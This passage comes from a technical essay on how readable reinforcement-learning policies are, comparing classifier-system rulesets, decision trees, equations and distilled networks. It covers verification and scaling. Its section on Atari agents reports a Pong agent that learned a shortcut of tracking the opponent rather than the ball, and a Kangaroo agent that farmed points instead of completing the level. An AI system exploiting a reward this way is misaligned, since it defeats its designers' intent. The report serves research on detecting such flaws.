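The extra information makes the rule sets larger. In Orhand and Ayadi's experiments on the same mazes, BEACS produced between 40 and about 6,800 rules. With a search tool, a reader can trace a short chain of events through 6,800 rules, but nobody will understand the whole map by reading it. Bull also reports that ACS2 sometimes had difficulty learning an accurate map and accurate payoffs at the same time, so a later system, XACS, used a variant of XCSF to learn the values of states separately.

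Even a ruleset that predicts everything correctly can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the system picks an action. When ACS2 picks its best action, it considers only rules that predict a change. This is useful in mazes because it stops the agent from bumping into walls. But in the corner cell, bumping into the wall is the best action, and ACS2 would ignore a rule that correctly predicted no change, however high its predicted payoff.

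Orhand and Ayadi removed this preference and found little difference in most mazes, but a large one in cart-pole, a standard problem in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Success in cart-pole means keeping things much as they are. BEACS solved the problem in all 30 runs without the preference and in none with it. ACS2 failed in all 30 runs both with and without the preference.

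### States that look alike

Predicting the next state works only if the agent can tell which state it is in. Two places in a maze often look the same to an agent that sees only the eight neighbouring squares. A rule that matches both places may predict correctly in only one of them, and a reader tracing the rules can't tell which place the agent has reached.

BEACS is designed to detect states that look alike and to learn short sequences of actions to get past them. It identified 1,490 of the 1,590 cases across all runs in the 2022 tests. In 90 of the 100 cases it missed, it detected no ambiguity at all. This can happen when two states look the same and the same actions lead from both to states that also look the same. No existing anticipatory system could tell such states apart.

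Schönberner and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Mateusz Łabędzki and Olgierd Unold that tested ACS2 and its main successors on 26 mazes. Even BEACS couldn't fully distinguish look-alike states in the complex mazes, and Łabędzki and Unold suggest giving the systems a memory. Memory would probably help the agent, but it would make the rules harder to read, because the action would depend on the agent's past as well as what it currently perceives.

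Randomness can hinder learning even when every state is distinct. After Unold and Franczyk trained ACS2 for 2,000 episodes on a slippery 4-by-4 FrozenLake, it reached the goal in only about 46 of 500 test episodes. Relearning from stored experiences raised this to 63 at best. Treating places the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals lowered it to between 30 and 36. Unold and Franczyk suspect that the system mistook lucky slips for the effects of its actions. If so, a reader who trusted the resulting rules would also be wrong about what those actions cause.

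### How a readable policy exposed a flaw in Pong

The clearest example of a readable policy revealing a bad strategy comes from agents that aren't LCSs. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that play Atari games by choosing actions in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. The second computes relations between the objects, such as distance, using functions that people chose in advance. A small neural network then learns to pick actions from these relations. Finally, an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that plays the game, so the tree's branches are the agent's actual policy.

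In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues examined the branch behind one of the agent's moves and found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The reason was that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%, so following the opponent works nearly as well as following the ball.

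To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep-network agents, although a common method for highlighting the parts of the screen that influence a decision had marked the ball and both paddles as important. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the agent's inputs, and the resulting agents could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

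This is strong evidence that readable policies can be useful, because watching ordinary games would probably not have revealed the problem. However, the branch alone didn't show that anything was wrong. Following the opponent's paddle is a good strategy in the standard game, much as pressing Left is on very slippery ice. Delfosse and colleagues also needed knowledge of how the opponent moves and an experiment. Once they had thought of it, the experiment worked just as well on networks that nobody could read.

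They also didn't need to understand the whole policy, because a single branch was enough to raise the suspicion. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the rules behind a single action in a tree of this kind, but can't work through a deep tree.

An LCS might have made the same flaw harder to spot. An agent that receives the difference in height as an input can express "the opponent's paddle is higher than mine" as one comparison. With only the two heights, interval rules would have to approximate that condition with a staircase of rectangles, and a reader might not recognise the pattern. In the same study, removing the relations hurt the tree agents in six of nine games.

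The problem in Kangaroo was different from the one in Pong, where the reward was fine but the strategy was fragile. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. The agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which was a good strategy for the wrong reward. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the agents then completed the level. Reading the policy was less important here, since anyone watching the game could see that the kangaroo wasn't climbing.

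### Inspecting and editing LCS rules

Schönberner and colleagues describe several practical projects in which researchers inspected LCS rules. In one, speed-control rules for aircraft approaching Tokyo reduced flight time and fuel use in simulation, and people could analyse the rules sector by sector. In another, a crowd simulation, ACS2's rules helped explain how pedestrians move around obstacles. A third used a system like XCSF to work out from pilots' survey answers how they weigh factors such as wind and runway condition. These are good uses of readable rules, but none of the summaries by Schönberner and colleagues mentions anyone finding a flaw in a policy by reading it and then correcting the rules. Büttner and von Mammen changed the reward, not the rules, when their Snake agent went in circles.

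How easy a correction is depends on how the ruleset chooses actions. Take the earlier rule that sends the agent right in the top three rows and into the hole at (3,2). In an ordered list, an engineer can put a new rule above it:

> IF x = 2 AND y = 2 THEN Up

This changes the action in only one cell, and on firm ice the agent now walks around the hole. In XCSF, the engineer would have to give the same rule a payoff prediction and a fitness that make the average for Up exceed the averages for the other three actions. If the system were still learning, it might later undo the change.

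Orhand and Ayadi propose leaving the learned rules unchanged and checking each action before the agent takes it. The checker is an *ontology*, a formal description of a subject that experts write and a computer can reason with. The agent submits its intended action and a matching rule. The checker infers the predicted next cell from the rule's effect, and approves the move if that cell is open and not marked as dangerous. Otherwise it rejects the move or suggests another, and gives a reason in words.

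In their example, an agent at (1,4) wants to go north into a cell whose danger it cannot perceive. The ontology includes the experts' knowledge of the danger, so it rejects the move and suggests going north-east. Reading the agent's rules would not have revealed this danger, because the agent had never learned about it. The experts could also add a new danger to the ontology later without retraining anything.

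The proposal is promising and uses the effect part of the rules well, but so far it consists of a design and two worked examples, and Orhand and Ayadi have not yet connected the two systems. They point out that the agent could get stuck if the ontology rejects every action. Checking only the most likely next cell would also fail on slippery ice. In the corner cell at a slip probability of 0.5, pressing Down most likely leads to the goal, so the check would approve it even though it lands the agent in the hole a quarter of the time. The ontology would have to check every outcome the rule lists, which BEACS's counts would make possible.

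### What a formal check needs

Formal verification goes further than vetting single moves because it can prove something about everything an agent will ever do. An early example is VIPER, an algorithm that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) and that Delfosse and colleagues later used to make their trees. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a deep network and then replace it. Its trees were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method, and checking them scaled orders of magnitude better than the methods available for deep networks.

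Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of Pong. For the Atari version, they could verify the tree's robustness, roughly that small changes in the input don't change its action. They couldn't prove that it never loses, because they had no description of how the game responds to each action.

The same limit applies to rulesets. From the rules alone, including all their numbers, a program can work out which action the agent takes in every state, whether any state is uncovered (as many are in the Mountain Car policy) and whether the policy uses an input it shouldn't, such as the opponent's paddle. To find out whether the agent will reach the goal, how long it will take or whether another action would be better, the program also needs the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in each state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a policy $\pi$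 is then the solution of one equation per state:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\bigl[r(s,\pi(s),s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $V$ is 0 once the episode has ended. On the 8 grid this means 53 equations, which a computer solves instantly. The two formulas for the corner cell are the same calculation for a single state. People are unlikely to manage it by eye, given how badly the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did at judging whether plans would succeed.

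In most real tasks, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. An anticipatory LCS can estimate them from its counts, but their accuracy depends on its experience, and a proof based on the estimates inherits their errors. Even for cart-pole, whose physics is well understood, Bastani and colleagues proved stability for an approximation of the equations of motion.

Even a perfect model wouldn't show that the reward was the right one. At a slip probability of 0.1, the optimal policy in the corner cell is to press Down, and the agent falls into the hole about 5% of the time. If the agent were an expensive robot, its owner might prefer "go left" and accept an average wait of 20 moves to avoid that risk. Down would pass every check against the reward, so the owner would discover that the reward didn't match their preference only by looking at how often the robot falls in.

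## Comparison with deep networks and other readable policies

The contrast between readable rules and opaque networks matters only on tasks that both can learn. The FrozenLake experiments can't show whether LCSs perform as well as networks, because Bishop and colleagues compared LCSs only with each other and left comparison with other approaches for later.

### Whether XCS can learn the same tasks

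Schönberner and colleagues note that researchers rarely test XCS against other reinforcement-learning methods. The broadest test they describe is a 2026 study by Marco Steinberger and others, who ran XCS and established algorithms on 51 problem instances from five benchmarks. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and handled noise well. It failed completely on two of the five benchmarks, where a readable ruleset is of little use because the policy it describes doesn't work.

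In *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020) compared XCS with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action. The network did at least as well on all three of their multi-step tasks. The difference was especially clear on Mountain Car, where XCS failed to find a solution in 29 of 30 runs and the network failed in 3.

Stein and colleagues blame *overgeneral* rules. XCS favours the broadest rules that still seem accurate, but it can estimate accuracy only from states the agent visits. In Mountain Car, an untrained agent spends most of its time near the valley floor. A rule that covers both the floor and the right-hand slope can therefore seem accurate even if its predictions for the slope are badly wrong. Such rules eventually displace the narrower ones the agent needs.

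When Stein and colleagues started episodes from more varied states, the failures on Mountain Car disappeared. This supports their explanation, but starting the agent in any chosen state is easy in a simulator and often impossible with a real machine. XCS had similar help in the FrozenLake experiments, where the agent could start from any frozen cell, so it may have done better there than it would from a single starting point.

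The main purpose of the study was to add *experience replay* to XCS. In this technique, which deep Q-networks depend on, a learner stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Replay helped XCS on one-step tasks but made the problem of overgeneral rules worse on longer ones. The stored experiences came from the same few overvisited states, so XCS rated misleading rules as accurate even sooner.

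Overgeneral rules can also mislead readers. They are short and cover many states, so they score well on most measures of compactness, and they are wrong mainly in situations the agent rarely encounters.

The Mountain Car failures come from how XCS learns, not from its use of rules. Fuzzy MoCoCo's three-rule policy gets the car out almost as fast as possible. Stein and colleagues used a version of the task with sparser rewards, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the three-rule policy shows that a short ruleset can solve Mountain Car.

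### Rules in larger state spaces

Tasks with many inputs can also require a very large number of rules. Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2026) point out in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* that if a system has to divide each of $n$ inputs into $m$ intervals, the number of rules can grow as $m^n$. With ten intervals per input, a system could need up to 100 rules for two inputs and a million for six.

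That is the worst case, and many tasks are much easier. SAMUEL used at most 32 rules for a missile-dodging task with six sensors. But it only had to find good actions, whereas XCSF is meant to predict the payoff of every action, which requires finer distinctions.

Shiraishi and colleagues propose KACS, a system that avoids the exponential growth. It relies on a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition. KACS learns a separate ruleset for each of these one-variable functions, and $n$ inputs require $2n^2 + 3n + 1$ of them. Six inputs with ten rules per ruleset therefore give 91 rulesets and 910 rules. In tests on predicting numerical values, KACS was competitive with an XCSF-style system in many settings while using 2% to 40% as many parameters.

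A KACS rule has one interval and two prediction weights, so it is simpler than any XCSF rule with several inputs. But KACS adds up the outputs of its first rulesets, passes the sums to further rulesets and adds up the results again. The second-stage conditions therefore apply to sums that have no everyday meaning. Shiraishi and colleagues explicitly decline to call the whole model more interpretable just because it has fewer rules or parameters.

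Simple LCSs also scale poorly on visual puzzles. Schönberner and colleagues describe a study by Cameron Coombe and others on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The LCSs solved a variety of puzzles using patches of 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cells, but failed with larger patches.

### Networks inside the rules

Another way to deal with harder tasks is to combine an LCS with a neural network. Schönberner and colleagues cover several such hybrids from 2024 to 2026. They differ in what they leave for people to read:

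| Hybrid | What people can still read | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| A network computes each rule's payoff prediction | Where the rule applies and which action it is about | Why one action's estimate is higher than another's |
| A network decides whether a rule matches | The action | When the rule applies |
| A network compresses images into a few values | The intervals and actions | What the values mean |
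| A language model matches rules written in ordinary language | The wording of the rule | Exactly when the model will consider it a match |
| XCS gives reasons for another learner's actions | The reasons | Whether the other learner acted on them |

In the first kind, every rule has an ordinary rectangular condition and contains a small network. This is the version of XCSF that did at least as well with fewer than 60 random rules as with evolved ones. Schönberner and Tomforde note that random rules should almost never be the best possible, so they conclude that the genetic algorithm could be improved, particularly at producing smaller populations.

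The result also weakens the case for calling such a system readable. XCSF creates these rules by drawing a box of random size around a state that no rule covers yet. The edges of the box reflect chance more than the task, so the networks must determine most of the system's behavior. Even with fewer than 60 rules, a reader has to run the network in every matching rule to predict an action.

If the agent misbehaves in one part of the state space, an engineer can still narrow the search to the networks whose boxes include that part, which isn't possible with a single large network.

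In the second kind, the network replaces the condition, or both the condition and the action. Schönberner and others found in 2026 that both versions can outperform rectangular conditions in multi-step tasks, probably because they can draw boundaries of any shape, which also makes the boundaries hard to describe.

For tasks with image inputs, Schönberner and others trained a network to compress greyscale pictures and then ran XCSF on the compressed values. Training the compressor required images collected by another reinforcement-learning method, so the LCS depended on a different learner. Just shrinking the pictures also worked well. A condition on a shrunken picture at least refers to the brightness of a particular patch, although there may be many patches. Schönberner and others expect the compressor to do better once images are so complex that shrinking loses too much detail.

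ROIL, by Yossathorn Tianrungroj and Hitoshi Iba, is a hybrid of a learning classifier system and a language model. It learns from demonstrations of text-based tasks, and it outperformed ReAct, a well-known method for making a language model act step by step. The language model matches and improves the rules. A version that added evolution did no better, so ROIL's success isn't evidence for evolutionary search.

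ROIL's rules may well be the easiest in the field to read because they are written in ordinary language. But the policy also includes the language model that applies them. Two models could apply the same rule differently, so a reader would have to guess how the one in use will apply it. With interval rules, a reader can always tell whether a condition holds.

In the last hybrid, Exanna, a Q-learner chooses the actions and XCS produces rationales for them. Sz-Ting Tzeng and others report that, in a simulated pandemic, agents had better social experiences and resolved more conflicts this way. But the rules are not the policy, so Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies in full.

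### What people can read from a network

People can find out a fair amount about a network policy by means other than reading its weights, which tells them little.

A reader can run a deep network in any state to see its action. If the network estimates action values, the reader also gets a predicted payoff for every action, which is most of the explanation XCSF provides. Other networks give each action a probability. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) uses a learning method that assigns nearly equal probabilities to actions of similar quality, so a reader can see whether the choice was close.

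A logic solver can also answer some questions about whole regions of states. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where one can ask whether the policy would push the craft downward in any state close to the ground. Kohler and colleagues tested 500 random questions of this type on small networks for each task. The time needed rose steeply with network size, in line with a theoretical result that it grows exponentially, so the method is far less practical for large networks.

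None of this provides a short statement of the conditions under which the network picks an action. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which proposes readable programs for scheduling, still calls it difficult to explain why a neural policy chose one scheduling method over another. A fair version of the premise is that people can examine a network's behaviour, sometimes quite thoroughly, but can't read off its general strategy. LCS rules have an advantage only when they make their own general strategy visible.

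### Trees, equations and programs

Rulesets aren't the only alternative to a network. Kohler and colleagues print a policy for Mountain Car that computes three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{right} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The car takes the action with the highest score. This looks less friendly than three rules in words, but a little algebra helps. Left beats right whenever

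$$v < 0.044x + 0.013$$

Near the valley floor, where $x$ is about −0.5, the car therefore pushes left only if it is already moving left at more than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, unless it is moving right so fast that the policy selects the third option, coasting. This is much the same strategy as the fuzzy policy's, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving.

The equations contain nine numbers, and the fuzzy policy contains eight numbers and three rules, so neither is clearly more compact. The equations give an action in every state, whereas the fuzzy policy has gaps. Kohler and colleagues print the equations to illustrate a format, so they aren't evidence about which policy performs better. They show that a policy can be short and open to analysis without containing any LCS-style rules.

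Fuzzy controllers and equations have done well on real equipment too. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler compared three methods that learn such policies with three less readable reinforcement-learning methods and two classical controller-design methods on the cart-pole task. All eight had to learn from the same recorded data, without testing anything on the real system. The readable methods produced policies that performed well. Hein and colleagues also learned an equation for a physical cart-pole from recordings of people controlling it, and the first equation they tried kept the pole balanced.

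Learning from recorded data would also be attractive for Pittsburgh systems, because PPL-ST needed over half a billion episodes on the largest slippery grid, more than any factory could supply. Engineers could first use the recordings to learn a model of the machine, then score rulesets on that model. They would still have to test the best ruleset on the machine, since it might have scored well because of the model's errors.

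*Scheduling That Speaks* describes learned programs that choose between standard scheduling methods. In one program, a condition adds up five weighted features, and if the total is above zero, the program picks the method that favours jobs with the most work remaining. The weight for available operations is +1.20 and the weight for variation in operation times is −1.84, so a reader can see that more available operations favour this choice and more variation counts against it. A set of intervals shows the direction of an influence less clearly. But the reader has to calculate the sum to know whether the condition holds in a particular state. The study leaves tests with human readers to future work, as LCS studies usually do.

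EVOTER, by Hormoz Shahrzad and others, falls between these programs and an LCS. It evolves whole rulesets, and its conditions can multiply features by coefficients and combine them with operators. Such conditions should be able to express "the opponent's paddle is higher than mine" directly, while interval rules have to approximate it with a series of rectangles. But each condition takes longer to understand. A newer version, AERL, evaluates rules on graphics processors and fine-tunes the coefficients with gradients, as in network training. Shahrzad and Risto Miikkulainen report that it was faster and more accurate on a breast cancer dataset.

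Decision trees are the most common alternative. Kohler and colleagues compare different kinds of policy by rewriting each one as a plain program with every calculation written out, then measuring how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. The time stands in for the work of following one decision, and the size for the work of reading the whole policy. Trees were easier than small neural networks when measured by time, but networks were sometimes easier than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. These measures are still proxies, but they treat different kinds of policy more equally than a rule count does.

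Kohler and colleagues didn't test any LCS, but the 8×8 grid gives an idea of how one would compare with a decision tree. A tree that halves the columns three times and the rows three times can identify any cell with six yes/no questions, so it can store the best action for every cell exactly. With PPL-DL's list of 21 rules, a reader may have to check up to 84 bounds. The tree is much easier to follow for a single decision, and its branches never overlap. But it could contain as many as 63 questions, so the list may be quicker to read in full. Coppens and colleagues chose rules over trees partly because they consider rules more compact.

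The evidence from human readers is also slightly better for trees. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies that found trees easier to understand than models based on equations, but these studies concerned classification. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for learning tree policies that performed well against a network and were more interpretable in a user study. No comparable study of an evolved LCS policy appears to exist.

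### Copying a network or searching directly

There are two main ways to get a readable policy. One can search for it directly, as LCSs do, or train a network first and then *distil* it, which means fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour. A common method of distillation, DAgger, works like this:

1. Let the trained network play, and record each state along with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree or other simple model to these examples.
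3. Let the simple model play, and record what the network would have done in each state it reaches.
4. Add these examples to the rest, fit a new model and repeat.

The third step matters because even small mistakes can take the simple model into states the network never visited. Kohler and colleagues found that methods with this step clearly outperformed plain copying.

One variant, Q-DAgger, also gives each state a weight:

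$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting well from state $s$. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. Take a FrozenLake cell three moves from the goal on firm ice, where $V^*$ is about 0.90. If there is a hole next to it, the worst action is worth 0 and the weight is 0.90. On open ice, the worst action is worth 0.81, so the weight is only 0.09. The tree therefore tries about ten times as hard to be right beside the hole. This is a sensible answer to a problem that compaction ran into, where one wrong cell could double the length of a journey.

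Distillation has a big practical advantage over training an LCS, because the network supplies the action to copy in every state. An LCS has to work out from delayed rewards which of its rules deserve credit. But a simple model may be unable to express the network's policy. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 simple policies from existing networks. The simple policies almost always matched the original networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole and Mountain Car, but on average they did not match them on simulated robots and Atari games.

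The number of inputs seems to explain much of this difference. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, where the state has 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. No kind of policy was best in every task. A small network had the best balance of simplicity and return in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. In some tasks, making the policy simpler didn't reduce the return.

Copying can also make a policy more complicated than necessary. Coppens and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-by-20 grid that has the goal in the top right corner and a patch of mud near the middle. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. If the examples contain a random choice between the two, the distilled rules have to reproduce a random pattern.

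Their solution is to record all the good actions for each state and let the rule learner pick whichever gives simpler rules. It scores a candidate rule by

$$\frac{\hat E}{E}\left(\frac{\hat P}{\hat E} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of examples and $P$ is the number for which the rule's action is good, while $\hat E$ and $\hat P$ are the same counts among the examples the rule covers. Suppose "right" is a good action in 60 of 100 states. A rule that covers 20 states and is correct in 19 scores 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07. A rule that covers 40 and is correct in 36 scores 0.12, so the learner chooses the much broader rule even though it makes a few more errors.

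Some of those errors may be serious, so a second stage runs the rules in the environment and refines them until they perform well. The refined rules are a better policy but may describe the network less accurately, which matters because Coppens and colleagues want their rules to explain what the black-box agent learned.

Researchers can shrink distilled policies further, just as they compact rulesets. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) turns networks into trees and removes branches step by step, so people can see which branches disappear and how the score changes. It judges interpretability mainly by size, which is a limited proxy.

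Direct search avoids mismatch with a network. It also handles ties automatically, because a Pittsburgh system gives a ruleset the same fitness whichever of two equally good actions it chooses. Direct search doesn't have to use evolution. *Information Templates* (2025) describes two ways of training a tree by reinforcement learning. The older one trains a "soft" tree, whose branches blend into each other, and converts it to yes/no questions at the end, which can change its behaviour. The newer one, SYMPOL, avoids this change by training the yes/no tree itself. SYMPOL's main attraction, like that of an LCS, is that the readable policy is the one that learned the task.

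LCS researchers could also try distillation, using a trained network to provide the right answers that SupRB and HEROS need. Choosing among a few actions is a classification problem of the kind HEROS already handles. Distillation would produce an evolved ruleset that didn't have to learn from delayed rewards.

### Whether LCSs beat other readable policies

In at least one direct comparison, a Tokyo air-traffic study that Schönberner and colleagues describe, speed-control rules from an LCS related to XCS outperformed a decision tree. The system learned its rules from a database of solutions that an optimisation program had already produced, however, so the study doesn't show that an LCS is better at learning a policy by trial and error. The study also concerned flight time and fuel, not how well people understood either model.

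The results from supervised learning are less favourable, since CART and RIPPER, which don't use evolution, sometimes did about as well as evolved rulesets. LCSs are plausibly easier to read than large networks on tasks LCSs can learn, but they have no demonstrated general advantage over trees, equations or other readable policies.

Some LCSs have abilities that these alternatives usually lack. XCS can keep learning while the agent is running, whereas a distilled tree stays fixed until someone distils it again. Anticipatory LCSs also store the likely result of each action, which neither an ordinary tree nor the Mountain Car equations do. To show that LCSs are the better choice, researchers should probably compare them with a tree that has the same inputs and a similar return, on tasks where these abilities matter.
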